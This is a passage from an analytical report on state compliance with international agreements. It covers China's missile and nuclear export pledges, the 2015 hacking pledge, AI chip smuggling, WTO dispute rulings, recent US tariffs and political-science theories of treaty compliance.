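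The words "inherently capable", adopted in 1994, settled an argument about how to measure the M-11's range. China could say that the missile was below the 300 km threshold because its advertised range was just under 300 km with an 800 kg warhead. American officials argued that it would exceed 300 km with a lighter, 500 kg warhead, and the 1994 wording adopted their way of measuring. Until then, China had spent two years complying with its own reading of the guidelines while violating the American reading. The two countries also disagreed about the facts, since China denied some of the transfers.

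China tied its missile promises to American arms sales to Taiwan. In a 1982 joint communiqué, the United States said it intended to reduce those sales gradually and would not raise their quality or quantity above recent levels. In September 1992 it agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, which is hard to reconcile with the communiqué. When the United States imposed the 1993 sanctions, a Chinese vice foreign minister said China might have to reconsider its missile commitment. China could argue that it was responding to an American breach.

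China published its missile export-control list in August 2002, 21 months after promising to. The list was close to that of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and exporters of the listed goods needed licences. China applied to join the regime in 2004, but the members did not reach the consensus needed to admit it, partly because the United States doubted China's enforcement.

The Congressional Research Service reports that, according to official US sources, the Chinese government has since ended its direct involvement in nuclear and missile transfers. But Chinese firms and individuals have continued to export relevant goods, particularly to Iran and North Korea. Between June 2023 and May 2025, the United States announced eight rounds of penalties on them for supplying goods such as propellant ingredients to Iran and equipment for testing large rocket motors to Pakistan.

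The State Department reports to Congress every year on whether other countries keep such commitments. Its 2019 edition said that Chinese entities had supplied controlled items to missile programmes in Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan in 2018. The 2023 edition said that the United States had raised a number of cases with Beijing in 2022 and that most remained unresolved. The 2024 and 2025 editions do not cover the subject. This omission does not clear China, because a separate State Department report from April 2026 still calls entities in China Iran's primary source for a range of ballistic missile equipment and technology.

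Most of this evidence comes from one government that publishes its conclusions but little of the intelligence behind them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition of the annual report for offering little evidence. Beijing says it enforces its export controls strictly, and rejects American sanctions on its companies as illegal and unilateral. But the accusations have been specific and come from administrations of both parties, so they are unlikely to all be wrong.

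Whether these sales break China's promise depends on what Beijing knows and could prevent. Lyle Goldstein, a specialist on China at Brown University, thinks it quite possible that such transfers happen without the government's approval, according to Defense Priorities' *China’s missile, nuclear secrets still spreading despite promises of non-proliferation, report says* (2026). Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said in 2017 that China had not devoted the resources to stopping them, and that after 20 years "it becomes a choice". His argument is stronger for cases that Washington has raised with Beijing, such as that of the businessman Li Fangwei. American prosecutors charged Li in 2014 with supplying Iran's missile programme from north-eastern China, after years of complaints and sanctions.

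### Why Chinese practice changed

In *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), Evan Medeiros, a political scientist who later advised Obama on Asia, argues that American diplomacy, using both sanctions and inducements, played a large and lasting part in China's shift toward stricter controls on weapons exports. Chinese officials also gradually came to see weapons proliferation as a danger to China, and the government trained specialists who could write and apply controls.

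The nuclear record fits this account well. The United States and China signed a civil nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but Congress would not let it take effect until the president had certified China's conduct. China made its 1996 pledge and tightened its nuclear export policy in 1997. President Clinton gave the certification in January 1998, so changing its exports gained China access to American reactor technology. On missiles, by contrast, Washington mostly offered relief from penalties it had imposed itself.

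China also viewed the two sets of rules differently. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as one of the five recognised nuclear powers, whereas seven Western-aligned countries had written the missile guidelines without it.

But these promises were also becoming easier to keep. China's ordinary exports grew enormously during the 1990s, so by 2000 it had much less need for the foreign currency it had once earned from weapons. The sales that continued were probably profitable for individual firms but hardly mattered to the national economy. It's hard to say how much American pressure would have achieved against a trade Beijing still considered important.

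### Reactors for Pakistan

China's state nuclear industry has built or agreed to build five power reactors at Chashma in Pakistan. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines forbid such projects in countries, such as Pakistan, that do not accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. China signed the contracts for two of the reactors before it joined the group in 2004, and members accept that earlier contracts can continue. The United States says that the other three break China's commitment, according to the Congressional Research Service.

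China replies that a 2003 agreement with Pakistan covers the later reactors, and that the projects are peaceful and open to international inspectors. The new reactors are inspected, but the group's rule requires inspections at all of a country's nuclear sites. China has also not published the 2003 agreement. If a general agreement like this could cover any number of future reactors, the exception for earlier contracts would have no limit, so the American reading seems better.

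The United States had weakened the same rule. In 2008 it persuaded the group to exempt India, which does not accept inspection of all its facilities either. The United States obtained a consensus first, while China went ahead without one, but Pakistan and China could reasonably see the exemption as a favour to an American partner.

The reactor dispute is better evidence about the Chinese government's own choices than the missile cases are, because a state company built the plants with official support. The government acted openly on a reading of the rules that suited it, much as the US government did with drones.

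### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

Obama and Xi announced the pledge on 25 September 2015. It covered commercial theft that a government carried out itself or knowingly supported, but not spying on governments or armed forces. The United States had long said that it did not steal secrets for its companies, so by its own account it gave up nothing. In the weeks before the summit, there were widespread reports that Washington was preparing sanctions on Chinese firms and individuals over hacking.

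The main attempt to measure what happened after the pledge is *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye. It counts 262 intrusions from early 2013 to mid-2016 by 72 groups that the company believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. Of these, 182 hit networks in the United States and the rest hit 25 other countries. The number of intrusions fell by 90% in two years, according to *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report carried by Fortune. Security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its word.

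The fall had begun in mid-2014, however, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye attributes it to several pressures:

- Its own subsidiary Mandiant had publicly tied years of corporate theft to a particular Chinese army unit in 2013.
- In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers, the first time it had brought such a case against foreign officials.
- Xi was centralising the army's hacking units and punishing officials who used state resources for private ends.

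The steepest drop in Chinese economic cyber espionage in the US came in the summer of 2015, just before the summit, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. FireEye suggests that Beijing may have arranged the drop to avoid embarrassment during Xi's visit. The threat of sanctions is another plausible cause, and a likely reason for the pledge.

The count is an imperfect measure of compliance. FireEye could see only some networks, mainly its customers', and more careful hackers would have been harder to detect. It also counted every successful break-in it detected, including spying that the pledge allowed. A state could have cut its military espionage and kept stealing trade secrets, or done the reverse, and produced the same total.

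Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Intruders at one American technology firm gathered data on navigation software. Such data could help a navy, a commercial shipbuilder or both, so its theft does not prove a violation unless someone can find out who used it. Google Cloud describes a similar problem with a Chinese group that has targeted engineering, transport and defence firms since at least 2013 in support of China's naval modernisation.

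American officials later concluded that China had broken the pledge. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative, after investigating Chinese technology practices, reported that the hacking had continued. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. In December prosecutors charged two people who they said worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The alleged hacking campaign, against companies that manage other firms' computer networks, started in about 2014 and continued after the pledge. China's foreign ministry denied that the government took part in or supported such theft.

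By 2018 the United States was also in a trade war with China and had an interest in accusing it of breaking the pledge. But Britain made a similar accusation that December, about a promise Xi had made to it in October 2015. Commercial hacking probably fell for a time, mostly because of pressure that preceded the pledge, and partly recovered as relations worsened and the work moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security. The pledge had no inspectors and no agreed way to tell commercial theft from military spying, so the two governments could dispute indefinitely whether it had been kept.

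### Smuggled AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers have moved large numbers of them there anyway, usually by selling servers to a company in South-East Asia that passes them on. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s reached China this way by the end of 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million). That would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Under the assumptions in the sketch of an AI agreement above, that much computing power in one place could reach the cap of 10²⁷ operations in about 44 days.

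Epoch, a research group, made two estimates and combined them. One starts from court cases and press reports of diverted chips, discounts them for false or exaggerated allegations, and then divides by the share of smuggling that anyone detects. The other multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the volume that each handles. The unknown detection rate does most to widen the range. Suppose that the known cases really delivered 150,000 H100-equivalents:

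total smuggled = 150,000 / share detected

If investigators detect 80% of smuggling, the total is about 190,000. If they detect 10%, it is 1.5 million.

Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although differences in how customs agencies classify goods may explain some of it. Chinese customs officers apparently recorded many of the servers that someone had hidden from Malaysian customs.

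The largest alleged case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged one of its co-founders over a scheme in which $2.5 billion of servers allegedly went to a front company that passed many of them on to China. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the servers sent to a Bangkok firm in the case would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while Thailand has only a few hundred. In Singapore, the head of the company Aperia has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation.

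Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, is a less certain case. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025. When Nvidia audited it in late 2025 at the US government's request, about 50,000 were missing. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of them in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch counts the missing chips among the known allegations in its April 2026 estimate but allows for the possibility that none reached China, which makes the estimate more uncertain.

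Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that Megaspeed, a customer, had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. He said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed did not want it to inspect every box, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia then stopped selling to the company. Huang had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating. In 2025 Huang had said there was no evidence of chip diversion, but he now accepted that smugglers were getting Nvidia-powered computers into China. If the manufacturer needed several attempts to count one customer's chips, inspectors under an AI agreement might struggle too.

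Chinese state institutions also appear among the buyers. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and other data to identify three routes by which restricted chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities. Chinese firms have also rented chips in foreign data centres, which was generally legal until the American rule of November 2026. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

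### What smuggling shows about policing companies

This smuggling violates American law, but it doesn't break a Chinese promise, because China never agreed to limit these imports. Beijing regards the controls as an attempt to hold China back, and Epoch notes that selling the chips inside China is not illegal. China did agree to end-use checks on some American goods, but that is a promise to admit inspectors. Chip smuggling therefore doesn't show that China breaks agreements. The missile cases are better evidence because China promised to control those exports and wrote the promise into its own law.

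Smuggling shows how much Chinese companies want advanced chips, and that a trade worth billions of dollars can stay partly hidden from the governments trying to stop it. Even the United States, which has strong reasons to enforce its own rules, could not keep track of servers that American firms had sold.

The smuggling is much weaker evidence of whether Beijing *could* police chips, since it has had no reason to try. Other evidence suggests it has considerable ability. China restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chip after Washington allowed sales again in July 2025. Beijing also requires rare-earth exporters to name their foreign customers. These controls serve China's own aims, whereas enforcing the missile pledge mostly served American ones.

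A government's response when another government names an offending firm is a useful test of its will to enforce controls. Japan delayed for months before prosecuting Toshiba Machine, under pressure from an ally it depended on. China had not resolved most of the missile cases that Washington raised in 2022 by the next State Department report. It might act faster under an AI agreement that it wanted for its own reasons. Enforcement would also be easier, because only a few large companies can train the most advanced models, while the suppliers of missile parts include many small traders.

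## How China, the United States and the EU responded to trade rulings

Since 1995, governments have had something close to a court for trade disputes. Panels at the World Trade Organization (WTO) decide whether a member has broken a trade rule, and a government that loses is supposed to change its policy. By contrast, no court could rule on whether China had broken its missile pledges, or whether hackers had stolen a file to help a shipbuilder or a navy.

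China has usually changed its policy after losing a trade case, though sometimes slowly or only on paper. World Trade Organization members have asked to retaliate against the United States for ignoring rulings far more often than against any other member. American tariffs in 2025 and 2026 also went well beyond limits the United States had accepted.

### From complaint to retaliation

A WTO dispute can go through six steps:

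1. **Complaint.** One member asks another for talks about a policy. They have 60 days to settle.
2. **Panel.** If the talks fail, the complaining member can ask for a panel, normally of three trade specialists, to decide whether the policy breaks the rules.
3. **Appeal.** Either side can appeal to the Appellate Body, which is meant to have seven members. The WTO then adopts the ruling unless every member, including the winner, objects.
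4. **Time to comply.** The loser gets a "reasonable period of time" to change the policy.
5. **Compliance review.** If the two sides disagree about whether the change is enough, another panel decides, usually with the same people on it.
6. **Authorised retaliation.** If the loser still has not complied, the winner can ask for permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods. The extra tariffs must match the harm that the policy is still doing.

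A government that drops an illegal policy by the WTO's deadline owes nothing for the years in which it benefited. The legal scholar Arie Reich found in *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system* (2017) that complaints filed between 2007 and 2011 took 28 months on average to produce an adopted ruling. An earlier count put the average time from ruling to compliance at 292 days. On these averages, a losing government could keep its policy for more than three years after the complaint without penalty.

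### What changed in 2019

The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because it needs three members to hear a case and the United States had blocked appointments until only one was left. The United States objected that the body missed its 90-day deadline, ruled on questions it didn't need to decide and treated its own reports as precedent, according to a summary by Japan's trade ministry, METI. The complaint about deadlines was fair, since Reich found that rulings were taking longer even as the number of disputes fell.

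A state that loses a WTO dispute can now appeal to a body that cannot hear the case. The WTO cannot adopt the ruling while the appeal is pending, so the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this *appealing into the void*.

On 30 January 2026, in a case brought by China, a WTO panel ruled against American tax credits that gave a bonus for using domestic materials (Naidu 2026, *Into the Void*). The United States again appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases because Washington has blocked appointments to it. On 24 February the United States also blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal from 130 countries to start filling the vacancies (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). By June it had blocked the selection process 98 times (Moroses 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection Process Again*).

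The EU in 2020 and China in 2021 appealed rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had too few members to hear them. China's appeal came after it lost a challenge to American tariffs on solar cells. But both have also joined an interim arrangement in which members agree to send appeals to arbitrators. *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* notes that the United States and India have not joined, so either can still block a ruling against it by appealing to the Appellate Body.

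Governments started 13 WTO disputes in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026), compared with about 38 a year in the late 1990s. Most of the evidence on compliance therefore comes from before 2019, when a government that lost a case could expect retaliation if it ignored the ruling.

### Overall compliance rates

Reich estimated that losers complied about 80% of the time. The estimate treats a request to retaliate as a sign that the loser had not complied, and Reich calculated it in two ways for 1995 to 2015:

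Disputes with a retaliation request / disputes with a violation = 27 / 141 ≈ 19%

Retaliation requests / winning complainants = 38 / 192 ≈ 20%

The second calculation has larger numbers because several members can complain about one policy. Both calculations are approximate. Some losers comply after a request, which would put the true rate above 80%, but some winners never make a request, perhaps because they are too small to hurt the loser, which would put it below. Reich assumes that these errors may roughly cancel out. Zhou and Kong write in *The misconceptions about China's WTO compliance untenable* that the WTO itself puts compliance at around 90%, but they do not explain how it arrived at that figure.

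Most of the failures involved the United States, which was the target of 26 of the 38 retaliation requests. The EU was the target of six. About 35% of the complainants that won against the United States requested retaliation (26 of 75), compared with about 10% of those that won against other members (12 of 117).

These figures somewhat overstate the number of separate American failures. Eight of the 26 requests concerned a single law, the Byrd Amendment, which gave the revenue from anti-dumping duties to the American companies that had requested the duties. Even if each policy counts only once, the United States accounts for more than half of the cases in Reich's list.

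China faced no retaliation requests in this period, which Reich called a seemingly perfect record. But Lester and Zhu (2018), in *China's Response to WTO Complaints Filed Against It*, list only 12 cases that China had fought and lost. If each had a 10% chance of leading to a retaliation request, China would still have had a 28% chance of avoiding one in all 12 (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). At the American rate of 35%, the chance would have been below 1%. The record is therefore good evidence that China complied more often than the United States, but weak evidence that it complied more often than other members.

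It is also out of date, because the United States has since asked to retaliate against China over two farm cases. Including them brings the total to two requests in the 14 cases China lost, or 14%, which is close to the rate for other members.

### Did China comply only on paper?

Three groups of researchers have looked at what China did after complaints. They agree on many of the facts but define compliance differently.

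Webster (2013) found in *Paper Compliance* that China had a strong record of changing its laws after rulings, but argued that such changes do not guarantee different conduct. China had left many inconsistent regulations in place, and its political and legal systems gave officials various ways to avoid complying. By this standard, a ruling succeeds only if foreign companies can do what it entitles them to do.

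Bacchus, Lester and Zhu (2018), in *Disciplining China's Trade Practices at the WTO*, used a much easier test, which was whether China had taken "some action to move toward greater market access". They counted 41 complaints against China from 2004 to 2018, covering 27 separate matters. Of these, 12 had gone to a ruling, the parties had settled or dropped 10, and 5 were pending. China had taken such action in 21 of the 22 completed matters. The exception was a complaint about textile subsidies that Mexico filed but did not pursue.

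Under this rule, a small concession counts as much as a full repeal. The authors, from the libertarian Cato Institute, were also trying to persuade Washington to file more complaints, so they had a reason to show that complaints work. But they acknowledge that some changes drew the charge of paper compliance, and Lester and Zhu's table gives enough detail for readers to apply a stricter test. Four of the cases show the range:

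| Case | Ruling adopted | What China changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, recordings and films | January 2010 | Revised most of its import and distribution restrictions by April 2011 | Kept two measures. Agreed in 2012 to admit more American films |
| Card payments | August 2012 | Repealed rules favouring its own network, UnionPay, in 2013 | Took no foreign applications until June 2017 |
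| Duties on American chicken | September 2013 | Reinvestigated and adjusted the duties in 2014 | A second panel found the new duties illegal. China removed them by February 2018 |
| Rare earths | August 2014 | Ended export quotas and duties by May 2015 | No breach recorded |

The card case supports Webster's argument. *How Influential is China in the World Trade Organization?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that China's central bank did not approve Mastercard's plans to set up card operations until early 2020. So UnionPay, whose monopoly had prompted the complaint, had more than seven extra years to build its lead in China.

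Weihuan Zhou, a law professor in Sydney, judges China by whether it corrected the particular violations in each ruling. Lester, writing for the Cato Institute, said Zhou's 2019 book reached conclusions similar to those of Bacchus and colleagues. In an earlier essay, Zhou (2017) found that China had complied satisfactorily and on time in disputes over trade in goods. It had done less well with anti-dumping duties, which a country charges on imports that it says foreign firms are selling too cheaply. China usually reopened the investigation and tried to keep the duty, as it did with chicken. Zhou argues that China learned this practice from other large WTO members.

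Zhou and Kong respond to the charge of paper compliance by arguing that a WTO member has to fix only what the panel found illegal, and may choose how. This is a fair account of the law, although they published it on a Chinese state broadcaster's website. Their argument doesn't fully answer Webster's objection, because a government can satisfy a narrow ruling and still keep foreign companies out.

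By October 2021 China had faced 47 complaints about 34 matters. The parties had settled 15 of the matters, and China had changed its policies after rulings in another 12. Among the completed disputes that did not involve anti-dumping or similar duties, China fell well short of complying only in the one about films. It kept some of its film restrictions and let in more American films in exchange.

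The farm cases are harder to classify. When China joined the WTO, it agreed to limit certain support for each crop to 8.5% of the value of production. In February 2019 a WTO panel found that China had exceeded this limit for wheat and rice in every year from 2012 to 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). China did not appeal, and in June 2020 it said it had complied.

China had capped the amount of grain eligible for its guaranteed price. As in the dispute over India's farm support, the calculation multiplies a price gap by the eligible quantity, so a lower cap reduces the official total. But the Congressional Research Service pointed out in 2021 that the government could still buy as much domestic grain as before, or more. The United States rejected the change and asked to raise tariffs on $1.3 billion of imports. The second case concerned how China administered import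 quotas for grain. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Challenges to China's Farm Policies* (2021) reports that in August 2021 the WTO agreed to China's request for a compliance panel on one of the two disputes.

### What followed the rare-earths ruling

The United States, the EU and Japan complained in March 2012 about China's export quotas and duties on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. These restrictions made the metals scarcer and more expensive abroad than in China, which favoured Chinese manufacturers. China said it was protecting the environment and conserving a limited resource. A WTO panel and the Appellate Body rejected this defence, partly because the quotas restricted foreign buyers without similarly restricting buyers in China.

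China had removed the quotas and duties by May 2015, 38 months after the complaint. Zhou calls its record remarkable given the strategic importance of such industries. But by then removing them probably required little sacrifice, because Chinese producers had too much capacity and, as Zhou notes, stood to gain from exporting more.

Beijing also kept control of the industry by other means. It taxed the mining of rare earths rather than their export, continued to limit mining and merged producers into six large groups under state control. These policies applied to rare earths sold to both Chinese and foreign customers, so they avoided the fault the panel had found.

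A WTO ruling also covers only the goods in the complaint. China had already lost a case over export limits on other raw materials in 2012. In 2016, a year after it complied on rare earths, the United States and the EU brought a third set of complaints, over materials such as antimony, cobalt and graphite. China removed the limits at issue in all three disputes, but it had not stopped using export restrictions.

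China justifies the export licences it introduced in 2025 on national security grounds, so a complainant would have to argue a different case from the one it won in 2014. By formally complying with that ruling, China gave up one method of restricting supply, but this did not settle whether it could restrict supply at all. A state could respond similarly to an AI agreement that limited only one training technique, by switching to another.

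### Cotton, beef and dumping duties

Brazil complained in 2002 about American subsidies to cotton growers and won its main claims in 2005. The United States repealed one programme, but a compliance panel found that it had not done enough. In 2009 arbitrators authorised Brazil to retaliate, including by suspending some protection for American patents and copyrights if its total retaliation passed a certain level.

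Brazil was about to retaliate in 2010 when the United States agreed to pay about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers. The two countries closed the case in 2014 with a final American payment of $300 million and some changes to export credit. Bacchus and colleagues cite cotton as a ruling that the United States has not complied with, which is right about much of the period before Brazil accepted this settlement. The threat of retaliation seems to have secured payments more readily than changes in farm policy.

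The EU held out even longer over beef. It bans meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and in 1998 the Appellate Body upheld complaints from the United States and Canada because the EU had not based the ban on a proper assessment of the risks. The EU kept the ban even after the United States began charging 100% duties on about $117 million a year of European food in 1999. In 2009 the EU offered a larger quota for hormone-free beef instead, and the United States gradually lifted the duties, although the ban is still in force.

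The United States was also slow to give up *zeroing*, a way of calculating anti-dumping duties. If a foreign company sells one item in America for $10 less than at home and another for $10 more, the average difference is zero. With zeroing, officials count the second sale as $0 instead of −$10, so the average dumping margin becomes $5. The United States lost case after case over this from the mid-2000s and did not abandon most of the practice until 2012.

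Domestic politics may be one reason American and European compliance differed from China's. Chinese ministries can often change a regulation without a vote, while an American president may need Congress to change a farm law, and European governments feared a public backlash over hormones. But a failure to comply does the same harm to a partner in an agreement whether the government is unwilling or cannot get its legislature to agree.

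### The American tariffs of 2025 and 2026

WTO members promise a maximum tariff for each product, called the *bound rate*. They also promise to charge all members the same rate, except under arrangements such as free-trade agreements. The American bound rate on passenger cars is 2.5%. In April 2025 Donald Trump added 25 percentage points to the tariff on most imported cars. That month he also added tariffs of at least 10% on most other goods, with different rates for different countries. On their face, these measures broke both promises.

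The tariffs also conflicted with free-trade agreements. South Korea's agreement with the United States had eliminated the American tariff on Korean cars, but under a 2025 deal the rate is 15%. Singapore had had tariff-free access for almost all its exports since 2004, but Trump imposed a 10% tariff even though the United States sells more goods to Singapore than it buys from it. In March 2025 he imposed a 25% tariff on Canadian and Mexican goods, then within days exempted those that met the rules of the three countries' trade agreement. He kept separate tariffs on steel and aluminium.

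The United States argues that trade agreements contain exceptions for national security and that each government may judge its own security needs. WTO panels rejected that reading in December 2022, in cases about Trump's first steel tariffs. The Biden administration appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had too few members to hear appeals, so the rulings did not take effect. The same thing had happened after a panel ruled against American tariffs on Chinese goods in 2020. The security argument is stronger for a narrow list of military goods than for a tariff on nearly everything from a friendly country.

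China, Canada and Brazil all filed WTO complaints over the new US tariffs in 2025, but American courts did more to undo them. In May 2025 the US Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency law, and an appeals court largely agreed in August. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the law does not let a president impose tariffs. The car and steel tariffs rest on a different law and stayed in place. Trump at first replaced the others using a 1974 law that allows a temporary tariff of up to 15% for 150 days.

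In these rulings, the judges decided whether Congress had given the president the power to impose the tariffs. They did not decide whether the tariffs broke a trade agreement, so the rulings did not enforce America's promises to other countries. US law also does not let companies sue over a breach of WTO rules. If Congress had clearly authorised the same tariffs, they would have been lawful in the US but would still have breached those promises.

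China and the EU have departed from WTO rules too. China answered American tariffs with its own without waiting for WTO permission. A panel ruled against one set of these tariffs in 2023, but China appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases, so the ruling did not take effect. In July 2026 the EU removed duties on American industrial goods. That is hard to reconcile with its promise to treat all WTO members equally, because the two sides have no free-trade agreement that would allow an exception. But these were mostly responses to American pressure, and the United States started the largest round of breaches.

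### Why American reports on China look so different

Since 2000, US law has required the trade representative to report every year on whether China keeps its WTO commitments. The Heritage Foundation's *How to Use the World Trade Organization to Deal with China* notes that these reports list successful disputes as well as many ways China falls short. The reports are much harsher than the compliance studies, but this is only partly due to the bias of a rival government that also negotiates with China.

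Much of the gap arises because the studies cover a few dozen matters, while the reports cover everything China promised when it joined the WTO in 2001. Its many commitments included lowering tariffs, letting markets set prices and keeping the state out of the commercial decisions of state-owned companies. CSIS describes these commitments as deeper than those of almost any other member.

China did much better on commitments that could be measured. Its trade-weighted average tariff fell from 32.2% in 1992 to 7.7% in 2002 and averaged 4.8% over the next 15 years. Tu Xinquan, a Chinese trade scholar, told CSIS that China could improve on services and some domestic policies, but that commitments there were "not so clear-cut". A panel can compare a tariff with the number in a schedule, but it would have much more trouble proving that a state-owned company bought a machine for political reasons.

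Lester concludes that the wider question is hard to answer without litigation, because accusers often identify neither the policy nor the rule it breaks. He and his colleagues think other governments should bring more cases. Blustein (2017) is less hopeful in *China Inc. in the WTO Dock*. He reports that trade experts of different political views broadly agree that the Communist Party's role in the economy is so broad and opaque that important parts of it lie beyond WTO rules. But he also found that many complainants had obtained redress. CSIS's *The WTO in Wonderland* judged the system only moderately effective at constraining Chinese industrial policy.

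Complainants also choose their cases, and they have reason to pick clear violations in published laws. CSIS counted ten American complaints against China that went to a panel, and the United States won them all. Fear may keep some governments from filing complaints. South Korea and Taiwan depend heavily on trade with China, and neither had filed a complaint against it by the end of 2019, although South Korea had protested in 2017 that China was punishing its companies over a missile-defence system.

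Some restrictions are hard to challenge because governments do not publish them. In 2020 Chinese officials reportedly told state-owned importers to stop buying Australian coal but published no order. A complainant would have had to prove that the instruction existed and then wait years for a ruling that could not compensate the mines for lost sales.

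## Statistical studies of whether states keep agreements

A list of trade rulings is a poor sample of how states behave because complainants choose which disputes reach a panel. A list of famous broken promises is also a poor sample. Political scientists have tried to get better samples by collecting data on all the members of a treaty, or on every alliance tested by war.

Several of these studies find that states comply most of the time. This is weaker grounds for trust than it sounds, because states tend to sign agreements they already intend to keep. Researchers who account for this often find that signing has a smaller effect on compliance, but they disagree about how much smaller.

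### Two theories of compliance

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, American lawyers who had both served in government, argued in *On compliance* (1993) that governments rarely set out to break a treaty. In their account, ministries argue over a draft for years before a state signs, so the final text usually reflects that state's interests to some degree. Once the treaty is in force, officials mostly follow it out of routine because they don't have time to weigh the pros and cons of every decision again.

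The article, which Simmons and Steinberg (2007) reprinted in *International Law and International Relations*, traces most apparent breaches to less sinister causes:

- **Ambiguity.** World trade rules banned import quotas, so the Nixon administration had Japanese steelmakers limit their own sales to the United States "voluntarily". Lawyers could argue either way about whether this broke the rules.
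- **Incapacity.** Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their use of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise.
- **Time.** A treaty may require new laws, new regulators and new equipment, and a snapshot taken too early makes a state that is on its way to complying look like a violator.

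If this is right, clearer texts, technical help and more openness will improve compliance more than punishment will. But Chayes and Chayes held that nobody can measure how well states comply in general. They treated the tendency to comply as a useful working assumption, which makes the theory hard to refute.

Some of the trade record fits the view that states fail to comply because terms are unclear, their capacity is limited or they have too little time. Many small trade ministries probably cannot compile a full subsidy report for the WTO, and Japan and the United States read their 1986 side letter on computer chips differently. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution fits less well. Its text was clear, its parties had enough time to meet their obligations, and those with more political capacity did not comply better.

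*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that compliance is generally high, but argues that states that do not want to punish each other can choose agreements that ask for little. It gives the example of a school district that cuts its orchestras' rehearsals. If the orchestras still make about as many mistakes at concerts as those in a rival district that made no cuts, they may simply have switched to easier music. The paper defines a treaty's *depth of cooperation* as the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done.

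They illustrate the argument with two countries that each charge a 100% tariff and agree to cut it. Suppose that the agreement is worth B to a country in each period and that cheating would gain it an extra G for one period. If the other side responds by restoring its tariffs for n periods, the country has no reason to cheat as long as

G ≤ B × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

Here δ is the value of a gain next period relative to the same gain now (0.95 in the example). As the promised cut gets deeper, G rises faster than B, so the punishment has to last longer. A 5% tariff cut needs only two periods of punishment. The deepest cut the two countries can sustain is about 37%, which requires a threat to end cooperation for good.

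This theory predicts that demanding agreements will be rare unless enforcement is strong, and Downs and colleagues found that many arms treaties had required little. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, would have let them increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%. Compliance was worse under the more ambitious naval treaty that five powers signed in Washington in 1922. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia*, for example, were each 20% heavier than announced.

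The arms treaties signed at the end of the Cold War are harder to reconcile with the paper's argument. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of weapons, and the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty cut each side's nuclear warheads by about 40%, but neither had an enforcement clause. The paper suggests that these treaties demanded less than they appear to, because the Soviet system that would otherwise have kept building weapons was disappearing. This explanation fits the 1991 treaty better than the 1987 one, which was signed when few people expected the Soviet Union to collapse. The 1987 treaty also provided for unusually intrusive inspections, so it may show that verification can partly substitute for punishment.

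Supporters of both theories cite the case of oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea had little success. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, so that oil would not mix with it. An inspector in port can see whether a ship has the tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Supporters of the first theory attribute the improvement to greater openness. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule made violations both easier to see and more expensive, so this case does not show which theory explains the improvement.

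### The selection effect

The *selection effect* is the distortion that arises because states mostly join agreements they already expect to keep. Suppose 60 out of 100 states already obey a rule, and only those 60 join a treaty that adopts it. The treaty hasn't changed any state's behaviour, even though every member complies and no other state does.

Now suppose another 20 states join and 10 of them start to obey the rule. Compliance among members falls to 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, even though the treaty has now changed the conduct of ten states. A treaty with a lower compliance rate can therefore be more effective.

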